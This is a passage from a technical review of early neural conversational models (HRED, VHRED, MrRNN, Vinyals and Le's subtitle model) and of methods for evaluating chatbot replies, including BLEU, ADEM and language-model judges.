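They also trained networks on conversations whose turns they had put in random order. The recurrent network's perplexity rose only from 27.2 to 29.0, and its average accuracy over eight tasks fell from 60.2% to 59.7%. So most of what these networks learned was not about how one turn answers another. It is unclear how far this applies to Vinyals and Le's subtitle model, because its output layer alone had some 200 million weights, while the networks in these tests had about 14 million.

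### The comparison with CleverBot

For a more objective test, Vinyals and Le chose 200 questions and put them to the subtitle model and to CleverBot, a popular web chatbot. Four people compared the answers to each question and picked the better one or declared a tie. If three of the four agreed, their judgment became the result for that question.

| Verdict | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vinyals and Le's model better | 97 | 48.5% |
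| CleverBot better | 60 | 30% |
| Tie | 20 | 10% |
| Judges disagreed | 23 | 11.5% |

The model won just under half of the 200 questions, and 62% of the 157 on which the judges preferred one system. If the two systems had been equally good, a result at least this favourable to the model would occur in about two of every thousand such tests. The judges were also fairly consistent. At least three of the four agreed on 177 of the 200 questions, whereas four people choosing at random among three options would do so on only a third.

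The judges preferred the model's answers to CleverBot's on this set of questions, but they were not asked whether the answers were good. For example, they called it a tie when the model answered "Who are you crazy about?" with "You're the one who's crazy" and CleverBot answered "Who are you?" Each item was a single question, so the test did not measure how the model handled a longer conversation. Vinyals and Le also chose the questions themselves.

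Vinyals and Le call CleverBot "rule-based", but its maker, Existor, describes a program that stores what its users type and reuses it (*Cleverbot Data for Machine Learning*, 2016). If a user types "hello" to an empty version of the program, it replies "hello", the only line it has. If the user then types "how are you?", the program stores this as something to say after "hello". In 2016 it had about 279 million exchanges in active use. To choose a reply, it compares whole lines of the current conversation with stored ones by their similarity as strings of characters, then returns something a person once typed at a similar point. Existor uses rules and lists of banned phrases only to decide which stored lines the program may use.

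Other descriptions agree with this one. MIT Technology Review's *How To Be Human* (2006) reported that an earlier program by CleverBot's developer, Rollo Carpenter, searched a database for the statistically best response. Shah (2016), in *do you think that clever bot could be revolutionary*, contrasts CleverBot, which captures its users' whole sentences, with chatbots that build sentences from grammar rules.

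CleverBot is thus a retrieval system, like those that Ritter and colleagues compared with their translation program. So Vinyals and Le showed that a network could beat one system that reuses human replies, but they did not test their network against one that uses hand-written rules. Retrieval also explains CleverBot's answers. When asked how many legs a cat has, it replied "An ant", which is probably somebody's answer to a different question. For a centipede, it correctly gave a range from thirty to two hundred legs, while the model answered "eight".

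The test format may have put CleverBot at a disadvantage. CleverBot works by matching the whole conversation so far, and a list of unrelated questions gives it little to match. Existor admits that the program changes the subject and forgets names, and a test of mostly factual questions exposes both faults. Existor's figures suggest that people come to CleverBot for company, with an average visit of around 12 minutes.

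Existor had also tried subtitles as training data, with poor results. It turned lines of conversation into lists of numbers and checked whether the change from "what is your name" to "frank" was similar to the change from "how old are you" to "40 years old". On a measure Existor designed, its chat logs scored 21% and film subtitles at most 3%. But Vinyals and Le's model learned from subtitles to answer a question about its name with a name and one about its birth with a date. A large network trained on 62 million sentences may have found a pattern that Existor's simpler method missed. Existor also offers its chat logs to other developers, so it had an interest in showing that subtitles are worse.

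### Attempts to match the result

Google did not release the model, so other researchers had to build their own versions. For *ChatEval*, a shared platform for testing chatbots, Sedoc, Ippolito and colleagues (2019) looked for a version as good as the original. They trained several encoder-decoders on subtitles and Twitter conversations and collected others from the web, but human judges rated none of them as highly as Vinyals and Le's. Size is one likely reason, since the networks they trained themselves had two layers of 512 cells, compared with 4,096 per layer in the original. When a later paper reports an improvement over "the Vinyals and Le model", the comparison is nearly always with the researchers' own reimplementation, which may be much weaker.

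The 200 questions stayed in use longer than the model because Vinyals and Le published them with the answers. Google researchers drew on them for the test set in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020). Sedoc and colleagues made them one of their standard sets and found that some of the questions, such as the one about David's name, hardly separate good models from bad ones, while "tell me something about your parents" separates them well.

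Lee, Lim and Sedoc (2020), in *An Evaluation Protocol for Generative Conversational Systems*, used the 200 prompts to rank eight systems and two sets of human answers by how many of the others each one beat. An LSTM encoder-decoder trained on questions from subtitles came fifth, behind both sets of human answers and two much larger systems. An encoder-decoder built with the same software but trained on Twitter came last. Many of the prompts are questions, so this suggests that the test largely rewards practice at answering questions, which subtitles can supply.

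The morality questions remained difficult. When a user asked for help learning more about morality, one of the two larger systems replied that it was not sure what the user meant by "morality", and a Transformer trained on everyday conversations replied that it was thinking of buying a new bedroom set.

This later work also shows that a few judges can distort a ranking. In one comparison on the 200 questions, a weak system beat the strongest one by two percentage points. Lee and colleagues found 54 judgements in which a judge picked the clearly worse reply, all from seven people who may have been guessing. Vinyals and Le required three of four judges to agree, which gives some protection against one careless judge but not against two.

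### What the training objective leaves out

Vinyals and Le did not expect their method to solve conversation, mainly because of its training objective. People talk to exchange information and achieve something, often over many turns, whereas the model learns only to predict the next line. In the VPN session, the model writes "great" after the customer reports success because specialists wrote it at that point, and the loss does not depend on whether the connection works. Similarly, if specialists usually sent one particular web address to customers with VPN trouble, maximum-likelihood training would make that address the most likely output, however many of them it helped.

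Vinyals and Le also noted that the model has no component that keeps its answers consistent. When they asked about its job in two different ways, it gave two different professions. It also has no source of general knowledge other than the training text. They found its answers short and sometimes unsatisfying, and thought that without a coherent personality it would struggle to pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to convince a judge that it is human. They measured progress by reading sample conversations, paying people to compare answers and calculating perplexity, and they saw obvious drawbacks in all three methods.

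## Did Serban and colleagues' turn-by-turn model do better?

In their own test, Serban and colleagues' turn-by-turn model, the hierarchical recurrent encoder-decoder (HRED), predicted film scripts only slightly better than a plain recurrent network that reads all the turns as one long text. Training on more data first helped both models far more than the turn-by-turn design did. The same group then built two successors, VHRED and MrRNN, which did better than HRED on Twitter and Ubuntu conversations.

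### Three networks instead of two

Serban and colleagues adapted their design from web search. Sordoni, Bengio and colleagues (2015), in *A Hierarchical Recurrent Encoder-Decoder for Generative Context-Aware Query Suggestion*, used a network to predict a user's next search from the earlier ones in the same session. After "cleveland gallery" and "lake erie art", the network suggested "cleveland indian art", which repeats "cleveland" from the first search. Serban and colleagues treated a dialogue as a session and each turn as a search.

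HRED has three recurrent networks, all built from GRUs. The encoder reads one turn word by word, and its final state is a summary of that turn. The context network takes one step per turn, combining the new summary with its own previous state, so its state summarises the whole dialogue so far. The decoder starts from that state and writes the next turn. After turn m, the calculation is:

| Step | Equation |
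|---|---|
| Encoder reads turn m | h(n) = GRU₁( h(n−1), word n of turn m ), with h(0) = 0 |
| Summary of the turn | u(m) = h(last word) |
| Context network | c(m) = GRU₂( c(m−1), u(m) ), with c(0) = 0 |
| Decoder starts | d(0) = tanh( D × c(m) + b ) |
| Decoder writes turn m+1 | d(n) = GRU₃( d(n−1), word n of turn m+1 ) |

Each GRU has its own weights. D and b are also learned, and they convert the context state to the decoder's size, while tanh squashes every entry into the range from −1 to 1. To choose the next word, the decoder gives each word v in the vocabulary a score:

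score(v) = o(v) · ( H × d(n) + E × word n + b′ )

o(v) is a learned list of numbers for v, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. H, E and b′ are also learned weights. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The loss is again the negative log-probability of the recorded words, summed over every turn.

Suppose one character asks "Did it work?", another answers "No", and the first says "Try again". The encoder summarises the question as u(1), the context network turns this into c(1), and the decoder predicts "No" from c(1). Then the encoder summarises "No" as u(2), and the decoder predicts "Try again" from c(2), which combines both summaries.

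Serban and colleagues expected HRED to beat a plain recurrent network for two reasons. Its context state could represent common ground, the linguists' term for what speakers have in common, such as the topic. It also shortens the path between turns. Exchanges in their film-script data average 53 tokens, or about 18 per turn, so in a plain network the last word of the first turn is about 18 steps from the start of the third. In HRED it is three steps away, two in the context network and one into the decoder. If each step multiplied the training correction by 0.9, about 15% of it would remain after 18 steps and 73% after three.

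The first word of a turn gains less, because its information still has to pass through the rest of that turn. Serban and colleagues therefore also tried a bidirectional version, in which one encoder reads each turn forwards and another reads it backwards. The backward encoder finishes on the first word, so its final state reflects the start of the turn more directly. The simplest way to combine the two encoders is to join their final states end to end. The other way uses all their states. For each entry in the state vector, it squares the values, averages them over the turn and takes the square root. The decoder can't work backwards, because the later words of a reply don't exist yet when it writes the first one.

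### The test on film scripts

Serban and colleagues trained the models on MovieTriples, their set of three-turn exchanges from film scripts, and measured perplexity on films left out of training. They also counted how often each model's most likely next word was wrong. The comparison included four n-gram models and the network that Sordoni, Galley and colleagues had designed for Twitter exchanges.

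| Model | Perplexity | Perplexity on third turn | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four n-gram models | 53.30 to 64.89 | 53.34 to 65.05 | not given |
| Plain recurrent network | 35.63 | 35.30 | 66.3% |
| Twitter network | 36.10 | 36.14 | 66.4% |
| HRED | 36.59 | 36.26 | 66.3% |
| HRED, pretrained word vectors | 33.95 | 33.62 | 66.1% |
| Plain network, pretrained on SubTle | 27.09 | 26.67 | 64.1% |
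| HRED, pretrained on SubTle | 27.14 | 26.60 | 64.1% |
| Bidirectional HRED, pretrained on SubTle | 26.81 | 26.31 | 63.9% |

Without extra data, HRED did slightly worse than the plain network. Starting with word representations learned from Google News lowered its perplexity by 2.6 points, while pretraining on SubTle, the question-answer pairs from film subtitles, lowered it by 9.5. SubTle has 93 million tokens, about nine times as many as MovieTriples. Serban and colleagues think it helped more because pretraining on it trains every weight in the network, not only the word representations.

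After pretraining, HRED and the plain network performed about equally well. The bidirectional version, the best hierarchical design, beat the plain network by 0.28 points, or about 0.015 bits per token. Pretraining had improved the plain network by about 0.4 bits per token, roughly 25 times as much. On the third turn, where context should matter most, the bidirectional version led by 0.36 points, and each model's score had a standard deviation of 0.19.

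Some of the gain from pretraining may have come from network size, since the pretrained HRED networks were also larger, with a context state of 1,200 numbers instead of 300. Pretraining can't have helped by teaching the model to follow longer conversations, because each SubTle example has only two turns, so the context network takes a single step before the decoder writes the reply.

Serban and colleagues attributed the design's small effect to scarce data and short dialogues, and they expected the differences to grow with more data and longer dialogues. *Multi-turn Dialogue Response Generation in an Adversarial Learning Framework*, a 2018 paper that used the same scripts, also describes the dataset as too small to train a dialogue model easily. But Serban and colleagues also wrote that the result "demonstrates the potential of HRED for modeling long dialogues", and three-turn exchanges can't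 demonstrate that.

### Did longer conversations help?

In a later test on the same film scripts, a flat model did better than HRED. Mei, Bansal and Walter (2016), in *Coherent Dialogue with Attention-based Language Models*, used a plain recurrent network with attention over every earlier word in the conversation, including the words of the reply so far. This also shortens the path between turns, because each earlier word is one step away from the word the model is about to write. After the same pretraining on SubTle, the model's perplexity was 25.52 over the whole exchange and 23.46 on the third turn. The third-turn figure is nearly three points lower than bidirectional HRED's, and the flat model's hidden state had only 300 numbers.

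Mei and colleagues also trained on Ubuntu support chats of 6 to 20 turns, but they didn't compare their models with HRED. Attention lowered the perplexity from 56.16 to 45.38. When the models had to pick the true next message out of ten, the network with attention was right 17% of the time and the one without it 11%, while guessing would be right 10% of the time. So a network can predict words passably and still be almost unable to tell which message belongs to a conversation.

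In *Generative Deep Neural Networks for Dialogue*, Serban, Charlin and colleagues (2016) directly compared HRED with a flat LSTM without attention on Ubuntu chats. They checked whether each model's reply mentioned the same actions (such as "install") and technical entities (such as "Firefox") as a person's reply. They measured this with an F1 score from 0 to 100, which is high only if the model's reply contains most of the person's terms and few others.

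HRED scored 4.34 on actions and 2.22 on entities, and the LSTM scored 1.18 and 0.87. This supports the prediction about longer dialogues, but the LSTM's replies averaged only 4 tokens, against 11 for HRED and 18 for people, which left little room for an action or entity to match.

The broadest comparison came in 2020. Lan, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Which Kind Is Better in Open-domain Multi-turn Dialog*, trained six hierarchical and two flat models with the same settings on four sets of conversations. Both flat models had attention. Their HRED was stronger than the original, because they let it attend to the summaries of earlier turns. They scored replies with BERT-RUBER, a program trained to tell suitable replies from random ones. On two of the sets, the scores were:

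| Model | DailyDialog (5 turns on average) | PersonaChat (12 turns) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat network with attention | 57.09 | 41.05 |
| Same, with added self-attention | 64.23 | 42.48 |
| HRED | 58.81 | 40.74 |
| HRED with attention to single words | 66.42 | 42.97 |

HRED did worse than the better of the two flat networks on both datasets, and on the longer conversations it also did worse than the simpler one. Four of the other five hierarchical models also did worse than the better flat network. The exception used word-level attention, and when Lan and colleagues added this to HRED, it did better than both flat networks.

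Their explanation is that a summary of a turn loses details. In one example, the first line of the conversation describes a man standing by a wall when "another man" walks up, and the last line is a question about how many people are in the video. HRED answered that there was one man. The version with attention to words correctly answered two and put far more weight on the first line. The better flat network also got this wrong, apparently because it attended mostly to the nearest lines.

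*DialoGen* (2022) makes a similar criticism, that hierarchical models generate the reply from the final context vector alone. Bahdanau and colleagues suspected the same bottleneck in translation. HRED has it at the level of the whole conversation, because it compresses each turn into one vector and then all the turns into another.

Other comparisons disagree with one another. *A Survey on Dialogue Systems* (2017) cites a systematic comparison in which hierarchical networks generally did better than flat ones. Piccini and Spanakis (2019), in *Exploring the context of recurrent neural network based conversational agents*, found that HRED picked up relevant context but was 35–40% worse than a simple encoder-decoder at producing grammatical and meaningful replies. Lan and colleagues suggest that differing settings and the use of only one or two datasets explain some of the conflict. Their own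 study is also limited, because they used automatic scores and no human judges.

The evidence gives limited support to Serban and colleagues' prediction. On long chats, HRED can beat a flat network without attention, but the advantage mostly disappears when the flat network has attention.

### VHRED: a random vector for each turn

In 2016, Serban, Sordoni and colleagues changed how their model produces a reply. *A Hierarchical Latent Variable Encoder-Decoder Model for Generating Dialogues* argued that HRED and plain recurrent networks are both limited because chance enters only when the decoder chooses a word. A person answering "Did it work?" first settles on something like "no, and I'm annoyed", then finds the words. Without that first step, any variety in the model's replies has to come from individual words, which depend strongly on the words just before them and weakly on anything further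 back. The decoder's state also has to represent both the next word and the direction of the whole reply. Because training corrections fade with distance, it tends to represent the next word at the expense of the reply's direction.

VHRED adds a list of random numbers, z, for each turn. A small network uses the context state to calculate the mean and variance of a normal distribution for each number. The model samples z from these distributions and passes it to the decoder with the context state. The decoder uses the same z for the whole turn, and z is meant to represent a decision such as the topic or mood.

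This makes training harder. The recordings contain the words of each turn but not its z, and the exact probability of a turn would be an average over every possible z, which is too expensive to compute. Serban and colleagues therefore maximised a lower bound, a quantity that can never exceed the true log-probability:

log p(dialogue) ≥ Σ over turns [ average of log p(turn | z, earlier turns) − KL(Q, P) ]

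P is the distribution for z that the model calculates from the earlier turns, both in training and in use. Q is a second distribution, used only in training, that the network calculates from the earlier turns and the recorded turn itself. The average is over values of z drawn from Q. The first term is large when z helps the decoder reproduce the recorded words. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far Q is from P, so it penalizes any information in z that the model could not get from the earlier turns.

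For example, suppose that z is a single number, that both distributions have variance 1, and that the mean is 0 for P and 1 for Q. Then KL is 0.5, so using z improves the training objective only if it raises the log-probability of the recorded words by more than 0.5. Early in training the decoder can't use z, so the easiest way to improve the objective is to make Q equal to P, which brings KL to zero and leaves z with no information about the reply. The decoder then learns to ignore z, and the model works like HRED.

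To prevent this, Serban and colleagues multiplied the KL term by a weight that rose steadily from 0 to 1 over the first 60,000 training batches on Twitter and the first 75,000 on Ubuntu. Information in z carries no penalty at first, so the decoder has time to learn to use it before the full penalty applies. They also hid 25% of the recorded words from the decoder during training, so that it couldn't rely on the previous word alone. They took both methods from earlier work on language models and report that the methods helped substantially.

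### VHRED on Twitter and Ubuntu

For the Twitter test, the group trained on about 750,000 conversations, which averaged six turns each. They compared VHRED with a flat LSTM, HRED, and a retrieval system that matches messages by their distinctive words. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, read a conversation and two candidate replies and chose the more appropriate reply or neither. They judged two sets of conversations, one with at least 20 tokens of context and one with at least 80.

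| Opponent | Context | VHRED preferred | Opponent preferred | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | short | 32.3% | 42.5% | 25.2% |
| LSTM | long | 41.9% | 36.8% | 21.3% |
| HRED | short | 42.0% | 31.9% | 26.2% |
| HRED | long | 41.5% | 29.4% | 29.1% |
| Retrieval | short | 51.6% | 17.9% | 30.4% |
| Retrieval | long | 47.9% | 11.7% | 40.3% |

VHRED won five of the six comparisons by more than the margins of error, which are about two to three percentage points. Serban and colleagues attribute its loss on short contexts to the LSTM's safe replies, which fit almost anything. They argue that raters accept such a reply once but that a user would tire of them over a whole conversation. This is plausible, but the test did not measure it, because each rater judged a single reply.

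Serban and colleagues didn't compare HRED with the LSTM directly, but the table allows an indirect comparison through VHRED. On long contexts VHRED beat HRED by 12 points and the LSTM by only 5, and on short contexts it beat HRED but lost to the LSTM. If preferences carry over from one pair to another, which isn't guaranteed, people would have preferred the flat LSTM to HRED in both cases. The LSTM's advantage shrinks as the context grows, as Serban and colleagues had predicted for hierarchical models, but HRED doesn't seem to have caught up.

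The researchers did not have people compare the models' replies on Ubuntu, because judging them takes technical knowledge that few Mechanical Turk workers have. VHRED gained little over HRED on the automatic scores. It scored 4.63 on actions and 2.53 on entities, against HRED's 4.34 and 2.22, and these differences are within the margin of error. Another measure compares the average word representations of a model's reply with those of the person's reply. On this measure, HRED scored higher for a single reply (0.58 against 0.54), but VHRED scored higher when each model wrote three turns in a row (0.78 against 0.74).

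VHRED looks better in the sample replies. In one chat, a user couldn't install Google Earth, and a helper pointed him to a command that the error message suggested. The user said he had tried it and got the same error. HRED's reply was to try that command, and the LSTM's was only "something". VHRED's reply was a request to post the file that lists where his computer gets its software, which is a reasonable next step.

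The results depended heavily on how the models were trained. In *Piecewise Latent Variables for Neural Variational Text Processing*, Serban, Ororbia and colleagues (2017) later retrained HRED and VHRED on Ubuntu with larger decoders and tried final weights for the KL term between 0.25 and 1. HRED scored 4.77 on actions and VHRED scored 9.24, but their entity scores were almost the same (2.43 and 2.49). A version of VHRED with a second set of random numbers, whose distribution can have several peaks, scored 3.72 on entities.

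In these tests the researchers fixed z at its median value instead of drawing it at random, so the doubled action score didn't come from random variety in the replies. The variable must have helped in some other way, perhaps by giving the decoder a better summary of what kind of reply was due.

Researchers used HRED and VHRED as baselines for years. For example, *A Static and Dynamic Attention Framework for Multi Turn Dialogue Generation* (2024) included both.

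### MrRNN: planning the reply first

The numbers in z have no readable meaning. Serban, Klinger and colleagues (2016), in *Multiresolution Recurrent Neural Networks*, replaced them with a plan made of words. Their model, MrRNN, consists of two HREDs. One writes a short "coarse" sequence for the next turn, based on the coarse sequences of the earlier turns. The other writes the reply itself from the earlier turns and the plan:

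p(dialogue and plans) = Π over turns [ p(plan | earlier plans) × p(turn | earlier turns, plans so far) ]

where Π means the product. A program extracts the plan from every recorded turn before training starts, so the researchers could maximise this probability exactly and needed no lower bound.

They tried two kinds of plan. The first lists the nouns in a turn, without common words or repeats, plus a tense marker. For a tweet about spray painting mostly outside but doing "some little stuff in the bathroom", the plan contains "spray", "stuff" and "bathroom". The second is specific to Ubuntu and uses 3,115 technical entities and a list of 192 actions that the researchers drew up by reading the chats. "Upgrade lsb-base and acpid" becomes the action "upgrade" and two entities. This plan also records whether the turn contains a command to type.

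Five people with some Linux experience rated the Ubuntu replies from 0 to 4 for fluency and for relevance. The comparison included an HRED that received the actions and entities from earlier turns as extra input but did not generate any for its own reply.

| Model | Actions (F1) | Entities (F1) | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRED | 4.34 | 2.22 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| HRED with extra input | 5.46 | 2.44 | 2.96 | 0.75 |
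| MrRNN, nouns | 4.04 | 6.31 | 3.48 | 1.32 |
| MrRNN, actions and entities | 11.43 | 3.72 | 3.42 | 1.04 |

The extra input alone helped little, so most of MrRNN's gain must come from planning the reply. However, the F1 scores favour the version that plans actions and entities, because it trains on exactly the terms used to calculate those scores. The noun version's entity score is better evidence, since that version never used the entity list.

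The human ratings are harder to interpret. A relevance of 1 meant "little relevance" on the raters' scale, and more than half of HRED's replies got a 0. The best average, 1.32, is closer to "little" than to "much", and the paper is inconsistent about which version earned it. The main results list 1.32 for the noun version, but the individual ratings counted in the appendix average 1.32 for the action version and 1.04 for the noun version. If the appendix is right, the same version did best on both human-rated relevance and the action score. Either way, both versions were rated more fluent than HRED.

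Some of the printed replies suit the wrong speaker. In one chat, a user asks how to back up his firewall rules and a helper gives him the commands, so the user should speak next. HRED's reply was "thanks". The reply from MrRNN with actions was that there was no reason to use the firewall program for that, which a helper might say. MrRNN's reply has more technical content, but HRED's fits the conversation better.

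The group also tested the noun version of MrRNN on Twitter, measuring how well the nouns in each model's reply matched those in the reply a person wrote. MrRNN scored 4.63, the flat LSTM 0.65, VHRED 0.46 and HRED 0.29. The test again scores what MrRNN plans, in this case nouns, but HRED scoring below the LSTM is consistent with what the Mechanical Turk comparisons suggested.

Serban and colleagues acknowledge in their summary of this work that their newer models often have higher perplexity than a plain LSTM, even though people prefer the newer models' replies. They conclude that maximising the probability of the recorded words is not a sufficient training objective.

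## How can one tell whether a reply is good?

Automatic measures can disagree with people's preferences, as perplexity did for Serban and colleagues, because a message has many good replies and the corpus records only one. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) give an example in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*. One speaker asks John what he wants to do tonight, and John suggests a movie. The recorded reply turns this down and proposes something active. A model's reply accepts and mentions that the film about Turing is out. Both replies make sense, but they share no words.

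### Shared words and similar words

BLEU, which dialogue researchers took over from translation, compares the model's reply with the recorded one. For each length n, it uses the share of the model's n-word sequences that also occur in the recorded reply, Pₙ. BLEU-2 uses single words and pairs:

BLEU-2 = brevity penalty × √(P₁ × P₂)

The brevity penalty lowers the score of a reply that is shorter than the recorded one. Suppose the recorded answer to "did it work?" is "it did not work" and a model writes "it did work". All three words match, so P₁ is 1. One of the two word pairs matches, so P₂ is 0.5. The penalty for writing three words instead of four multiplies the score by 0.72, so a reply with the opposite meaning gets a BLEU-2 of 0.51. "No, still broken" has the right meaning and scores 0, as does the reply about the Turing film.

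BLEU also doesn't use the message being answered. Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017), in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, point out that if John had instead been asked whether he had heard of any good movies, the film reply would still fit and the one about doing something active would not, but the overlap between the two replies would be the same.

Word-vector metrics compare two replies using vectors, the lists of numbers that represent their words. Words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors, so related words such as "film" and "movie" raise the score. The simplest metric averages the vectors in each reply and measures how closely the two averages point in the same direction, with a maximum score of 1. Greedy matching pairs each word with the most similar word in the other reply and averages the similarities. Vector extrema keeps the most extreme value in each position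 across a reply's word vectors, which gives less weight to common words.

### Do the scores agree with people?

Liu and colleagues tested these metrics on 20 Twitter conversations and 20 Ubuntu chats. Each had five candidate replies: a random line from elsewhere in the data, one from each of two retrieval systems, one from HRED, and one that a person wrote for the study. Twenty-five computer science volunteers rated every reply from 1 to 5 for how well it suited the conversation, and the researchers dropped two who agreed too little with the rest. They calculated rank correlations, which are 1 if a metric puts the replies in the same order as the people do and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

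| Measure | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Averaged word vectors | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Greedy matching | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Vector extrema | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Half of the raters against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

On Ubuntu, no metric had a statistically significant correlation with the ratings. The last row is a demanding standard, because averaging over eleven or twelve people cancels out much of their individual disagreement. Individual raters agreed only moderately with each other.

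Even the 0.36 correlation was mostly caused by formatting. Each turn in the Twitter data began with a speaker marker, left over from preparing the text for HRED. Two replies that both began with the marker and "i" therefore shared a two-token sequence, whatever came next. When Lowe and Noseworthy's group removed the markers, the correlation for BLEU-2 fell to 0.07, and no version of BLEU had a significant correlation. On the group's own larger set of 4,104 rated Twitter replies, the BLEU-2 correlation was 0.04.

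Results on the larger Twitter set do not support the defence that BLEU was designed for whole test sets, not single replies. In translation, BLEU scores for five systems had a correlation of 0.99 with human scores. Across the four sources of replies in the Twitter set, the correlation was 0.31 for BLEU-2 and −0.54 for BLEU-4, though four sources are too few to establish either figure.

These results also affect the evidence on turn-by-turn models. In Liu and colleagues' Ubuntu comparison, HRED scored 0.58 on averaged word vectors and a plain LSTM scored 0.13, but on Ubuntu this metric had no detectable relation to people's ratings of the replies.

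Perplexity doesn't require matching words, but it can mislead too. It averages over all tokens, and most tokens in a conversation are common words and punctuation. Suppose a model gives probability 1/1024 to the one informative word in a ten-token reply and 1/4 to each of the other nine tokens. The perplexity is 7.0. Making the informative word four times as probable lowers it to 6.1, but raising the other nine tokens from 1/4 to 1/3 lowers it to 5.4. Perplexity also measures the probability of the recorded reply, not the quality of what the model would write. A model can give many recorded replies a reasonable probability and still answer every message with "I don't know", if that is always its most likely reply.

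Researchers kept using BLEU and perplexity. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020) surveyed 20 recent papers on open conversation and found that 14 used BLEU and 7 used perplexity.

### Picking the true next turn

Picking the true next turn from a list, as in the Ubuntu task, avoids having to score free text. Lowe, Serban and colleagues (2016), in *On the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems with Next Utterance Classification*, gave this task to people as well as to a model. Each question had one true turn and four decoys drawn at random from elsewhere in the corpus, so guessing is right 20% of the time. The model was a dual encoder, a network that converts the conversation and a candidate reply into vectors and scores how well they match.

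| Who chose | Film dialogue | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid online workers | 66% | 74% | 53% |
| Eight computer science students | 70% | 88% | 84% |
| Dual encoder | 51% | 67% | 66% |

The task has a clear right answer, and people beat the model by a useful margin, except on Ubuntu, where the paid workers did worse than the model. But a random decoy can also be a good reply, especially in film dialogue, where many lines are short and would fit almost anywhere. The students ranked the true line first on 70% of the film questions and in their top two on 94%, which suggests that there was often one decoy they could not rule out.

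### Training a network to give the score

Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues tried to learn the score from human ratings. They collected ratings from 1 to 5 for their 4,104 replies and trained a network called ADEM to predict them. ADEM uses part of a VHRED model to convert the conversation, the recorded reply and the model's reply into vectors c, r and x, and then calculates

score = ( c · Mx + r · Nx − α ) / β

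M and N are matrices that the network learns, and α and β are constants that keep the score near the 1-to-5 range. The first product is large when the reply suits the conversation, and the second is large when the reply resembles the recorded one. On replies not used in training, ADEM's scores had a correlation of 0.44 with the ratings, compared with 0.12 for BLEU-2.

When scores were averaged by source, ADEM's had a correlation of 0.95 with people's, but there were only four sources, and ADEM had trained on replies from all of them. On replies from a source left out of its training, the correlation averaged 0.13, and it was 0.03 when that source was the dual encoder. Some of this drop was to be expected, since replies from one source differ less in quality than replies from four.

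In *Re-evaluating ADEM*, Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019) tested the network on Twitter replies that people had rated 4 or higher. ADEM gave them 2.75 on average, and most scores were close to that. Reversing the word order left the average at 2.75. The reply "fantastic! how are you?" scored higher than the true reply in 87% of conversations.

Sai and colleagues trace the problem partly to ADEM's formula. For a given conversation and recorded reply, the score is a · x − b, where x is the vector of the reply being scored and a and b are fixed, so any reply whose vector lies far enough in the direction of a scores well. They searched a large collection of tweets for replies with high ADEM scores, and people rated the top choices 1.9 out of 5 on average. A dialogue model trained to maximise the ADEM score could therefore learn to write irrelevant replies.

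### Asking people

All these methods are meant to approximate human ratings, which are themselves unreliable. In a pilot study for ADEM, raters scored how specific each reply was. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.12, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. When the researchers asked how common the reply was and gave clearer examples, kappa rose to 0.31. The raters agreed best on how appropriate a reply was overall (0.63), partly because the researchers had removed those who disagreed most with the others. The researchers kept only the question about appropriateness, although they recognised that it favours generic replies, which are appropriate to many messages.

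In *ACUTE-EVAL*, Li, Weston and Roller (2019) showed people the same two conversations and varied the question. When they asked which speaker was interesting and which was boring, 87% of answers agreed, compared with 70% when they asked which was more boring to talk to. Each version got only about 20 answers, so chance could explain the gap, but the pilot for ADEM found the same sensitivity to wording.

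The format of a test also affects its results. If people compare single replies, as in Vinyals and Le's test against CleverBot, they can't notice that a model repeats itself from turn to turn. If they rate whole conversations on a scale, the first systems they see affect their later ratings, so scores from different papers aren't comparable. In Li, Weston and Roller's method, judges read two whole conversations side by side and choose between one speaker in each. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared five ways of collecting judgements from online workers and found that the best one depended on the models being compared. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that users' ratings of language models reflect the users' expectations more than how well the models performed.

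### Language models as judges

Many researchers now have a large language model score the conversation according to written instructions. Unlike BLEU, this method uses the preceding conversation and doesn't need a recorded reply for comparison. How well the scores agree with people's depends heavily on the question being asked.

Agreement is high when the question is narrow. *NC-Bench* (Moore, An and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reply is the right kind of conversational move. For example, if a user answers an explanation with "Got it", the model should acknowledge this and not explain again. The judge and a human annotator agreed with a kappa of 0.90 on which replies passed. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for models that use software tools during a conversation, kappa was 0.68 for whether the model completed the task and 0.53 for the quality of the dialogue.

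*Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 agreed with the majority of human experts on 89% of its judgements of spoken conversations, while the experts agreed with one another on 77–88%. The comparison slightly favors the model, because a majority verdict is less erratic than one expert's and so easier to match.

Results are weaker when people rate a reply's content or style. For *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) hired professional writers to write everyday conversations, such as a chef guiding a beginner through a recipe. Language models wrote alternatives to the writers' turns, and five people compared each alternative with the original. Scores from language-model judges had correlations of 0.23 to 0.40 with the human ratings of whether the content was the same. A newer metric similar to the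 word-vector metrics, which compares one vector for each whole message, reached 0.58, but it had an advantage because it measures similarity to a recorded turn. The five raters often disagreed, with an average kappa of 0.33. When all five gave the same answer, the judges matched it far more often.

The figures were even lower in a 2025 competition in which students chatted with six chatbots and rated them on ten qualities, including empathy and trustworthiness, and teams built programs to predict the ratings. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best entry, a small language model that the organisers supplied as a baseline, had an average correlation of 0.17. The organisers ignored minus signs when averaging, so a program gained credit even when its scores ran opposite to the students'. With the signs restored, the average is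 about 0.12. For overall quality alone, the correlation was 0.38. All the programs ranked a Mistral chatbot much higher than the students did.

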